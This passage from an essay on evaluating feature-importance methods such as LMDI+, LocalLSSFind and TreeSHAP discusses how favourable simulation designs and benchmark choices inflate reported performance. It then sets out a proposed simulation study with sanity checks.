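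When the signal is weak, the penalty in LMDI+ can set every coefficient to zero. All the features are then tied and the AUROC is 0.5. This result is valid and should stay in the average, even though it looks like a failure. But if all the simulated outcomes are "yes", no forest can learn anything, and the experimenter should draw new data for every method.

Leaving out individual cases raises the same questions. Katakam scores only the cases that the network classified correctly, about 840 to 921 of 1,000 per seed, reasoning that the network may have used other features for its mistakes. The comparison between methods stays fair because they all lose the same cases. But Katakam attributes the errors on the nonlinear tasks to random noise in the labels. If so, the network may have followed the true formula in many of the excluded cases, and there was no reason to drop them. The results also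 don't cover people the model misjudged, who may need an explanation most.

### Formulas that match the method

Liang and colleagues tested LMDI+ on three formulas that all contain linear terms, and LMDI+ adds linear terms to the trees. They defend the formulas as realistic, noting that linear and interaction models are widely studied and describing the combination of linear and LSS terms as common in fields such as genomics. This is a reasonable defence, since a method deserves credit for exploiting a pattern that real data often have.

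Still, testing three formulas that share a helpful property can't show what happens without it. Suppose a patient's risk rises with the square of the distance from normal body temperature, so that fever and hypothermia are equally dangerous. If temperatures are spread symmetrically around normal, their covariance with risk is zero. The raw temperature column is then useless on its own, and LMDI+ has to rely on the splits, as TreeSHAP does.

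The match is even closer for LocalLSSFind, because Vuk and colleagues test it on LSS models whose features and terms meet the assumptions of their proof. The proof applies only as the sample grows without limit, so the simulations add useful evidence of how well the method works with limited data, but not of how well it works on other kinds of data.

Vuk and colleagues answer that an interaction has no fixed meaning without a model. The product *UV* is an interaction on the original scale, but its logarithm is log *U* + log *V*, a sum with no interaction. By stating a model, they can tell users exactly which patterns the method will find. This justifies the proof and the first set of simulations, but it is a weaker reason for comparing the method with TreeSHAP on the same data, because a doctor can't easily check whether a patient's disease follows an LSS model.

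### Tests chosen by other people

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, measured how much a method's reported performance can depend on the tests its inventors choose. They studied two pairs of methods, each pair designed for the same task, and tested each method using the data, competitors and measures from the other's paper. Three of the four methods did worse than in their own papers.

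SFMEB and MBCdeg both look for genes whose activity differs between two groups. This pair is especially relevant because the task resembles signal recovery, and both papers used simulated data and the area under the curve. SFMEB had the highest median score in 13 of the 15 settings from its own paper, but it scored below every competitor in 17 of the 24 settings from the MBCdeg paper. MBCdeg scored below every competitor in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings. The ranks changed a lot with the simulated data but little with the choice of competitors. Four methods are too few to estimate how common this is, and Nießl and colleagues acknowledge that their own expertise with each method affected the results.

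It would also be informative to test LMDI+ and LocalLSSFind on each other's simulations. The LocalLSSFind simulations contain only threshold terms, so LMDI+ would have to work without a linear signal. The LMDI+ simulations contain correlated columns and smooth terms, which the proof for LocalLSSFind doesn't cover. Using the single-feature version of LocalLSSFind would make the rankings comparable.

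A favourable simulation design can make even a useless method look good, whether or not the researchers have bad intentions. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a prediction method that uses importance scores from a random forest to set the penalties in an elastic net. They expected no benefit, and in their preregistered simulation it performed almost identically to an ordinary elastic net. After they changed the data-generating process, removed the elastic net from the comparison and reported only selected conditions, the new method appeared superior. They warn that researchers can get a similar effect by adding runs until their preferred method ranks first, or by trying several seeds and keeping the best result.

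Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, propose as a remedy studies whose main purpose is comparison, whose authors have no strong stake in any of the methods, and which choose methods, data and measures by rational criteria. By this definition, the papers that introduced LMDI+, LocalLSSFind and AGOP-IxG are not neutral comparisons, though that doesn't make their results wrong. AGOP-IxG gave the least importance to noise features on all three of Katakam's synthetic tasks. But in a test that removed the top features and retrained the model on two real datasets, it came last of five methods on one dataset and third on the other. The differences were at most 0.01, and Katakam points out that this test measures global rankings. Independent synthetic tasks would help show whether AGOP-IxG's lead extends beyond the original three.

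Boulesteix and Eugster also think that most comparisons use too few datasets, often no more than 10 to 15. Liang and colleagues used twelve. Their 30 runs per dataset make each dataset's result more precise, but any claim about tables in general is still based on twelve datasets. Even neutral authors have to choose how to design and analyze a benchmark, and *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) used a published benchmark to illustrate how much the ranking of methods can vary with these choices.

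### A simulation that a reader could run

The design below compares LMDI+ with interventional TreeSHAP and LIME on small tables. Two of its four formulas contain no linear terms.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find out whether LMDI+ ranks signal features higher than TreeSHAP does, and whether its rankings survive retraining |
| Features | 20 normally distributed columns with mean 0, either all independent or with each signal feature correlated at 0.9 with its own noise feature |
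| Formulas | A sum of five features; a sum of five squares; two AND terms with two features each; a switch that selects one of two linear rules with two features each |
| PVE | 0.1 and 0.4 |
| Training cases | 300 and 1,000 |
| Models | A random forest and a gradient boosting model, with settings fixed in advance |
| Answer keys | The features in the formula; for the AND terms and the switch, also a list for each case of the features that could change its expected outcome on their own |
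| Measures | AUROC, Nogueira's stability index, number of failures and running time |

The feature designs, formulas, PVEs and sample sizes combine into 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 conditions. Each needs 100 runs, as follows:

1. Set the seed once, at the start of the whole simulation. Save the state of the random number generator before each run, so that anyone can reproduce a failure. If several processors share the work, give each its own stream of random numbers.
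2. Draw the training data and 20 test cases, and use them for every model and method.
3. Train each type of model with five model seeds. Explain the same 20 cases from every model, with the explainer seed fixed.
4. Run LIME on one of the models with four more explainer seeds to measure its own sampling noise.
5. For each method and type of model, average the AUROC over the five models and 20 cases. Calculate the stability index for each case from its five top-*k* lists, where *k* is the number of signal features, and average it over the cases.
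6. Subtract TreeSHAP's AUROC from that of LMDI+. Over the 100 runs, report the average difference and its standard error.

This adds up to 32,000 models and, apart from step 4, 640,000 explanations per method. In the timings by Liang and colleagues, LIME took about 0.105 seconds per case on a table with 21 features, using 16 processor cores. At that speed, LIME would need about 19 hours for the 640,000 explanations, but almost eight days if each run explained 200 test cases. LMDI+ would benefit less from explaining fewer cases, because it has to refit every model regardless of how many cases it explains.

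Several checks can expose errors in the code or a bias in the design:

- **No signal.** Generate the outcome from noise alone and label five random columns as signal. Every method should have an average AUROC of about 0.5.
- **The same ranking for everyone.** Average TreeSHAP's absolute scores over the training cases and use the resulting ranking for every test case. If this does as well as the local methods on the case-by-case key, the test doesn't reward local information.
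- **A shifted column.** Add 1,000 to a noise feature in the training and test data. The splits still separate the same cases and TreeSHAP's scores stay the same, so if the feature rises in the LMDI+ ranking, the cause is the position of its zero.
- **The model's share of the errors.** Compare each model's accuracy with the best possible, and repeat the explanations on a near-oracle model.
- **Failures.** Recalculate the averages with each of the three treatments in the table above. With the AND terms and independent features, about one case in 16 has no relevant feature on the case-by-case key, and its AUROC is undefined. Leave such cases out for every method and report how many there were.

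With two types of model, there are 64 comparisons between LMDI+ and TreeSHAP. If the methods were equally good, about three would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The experimenter should therefore name one main comparison in advance and publish the results of all 64. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* provides a template for registering such a plan. Before the first run, someone with no stake in LMDI+ should add at least one formula on which they expect it to perform poorly.
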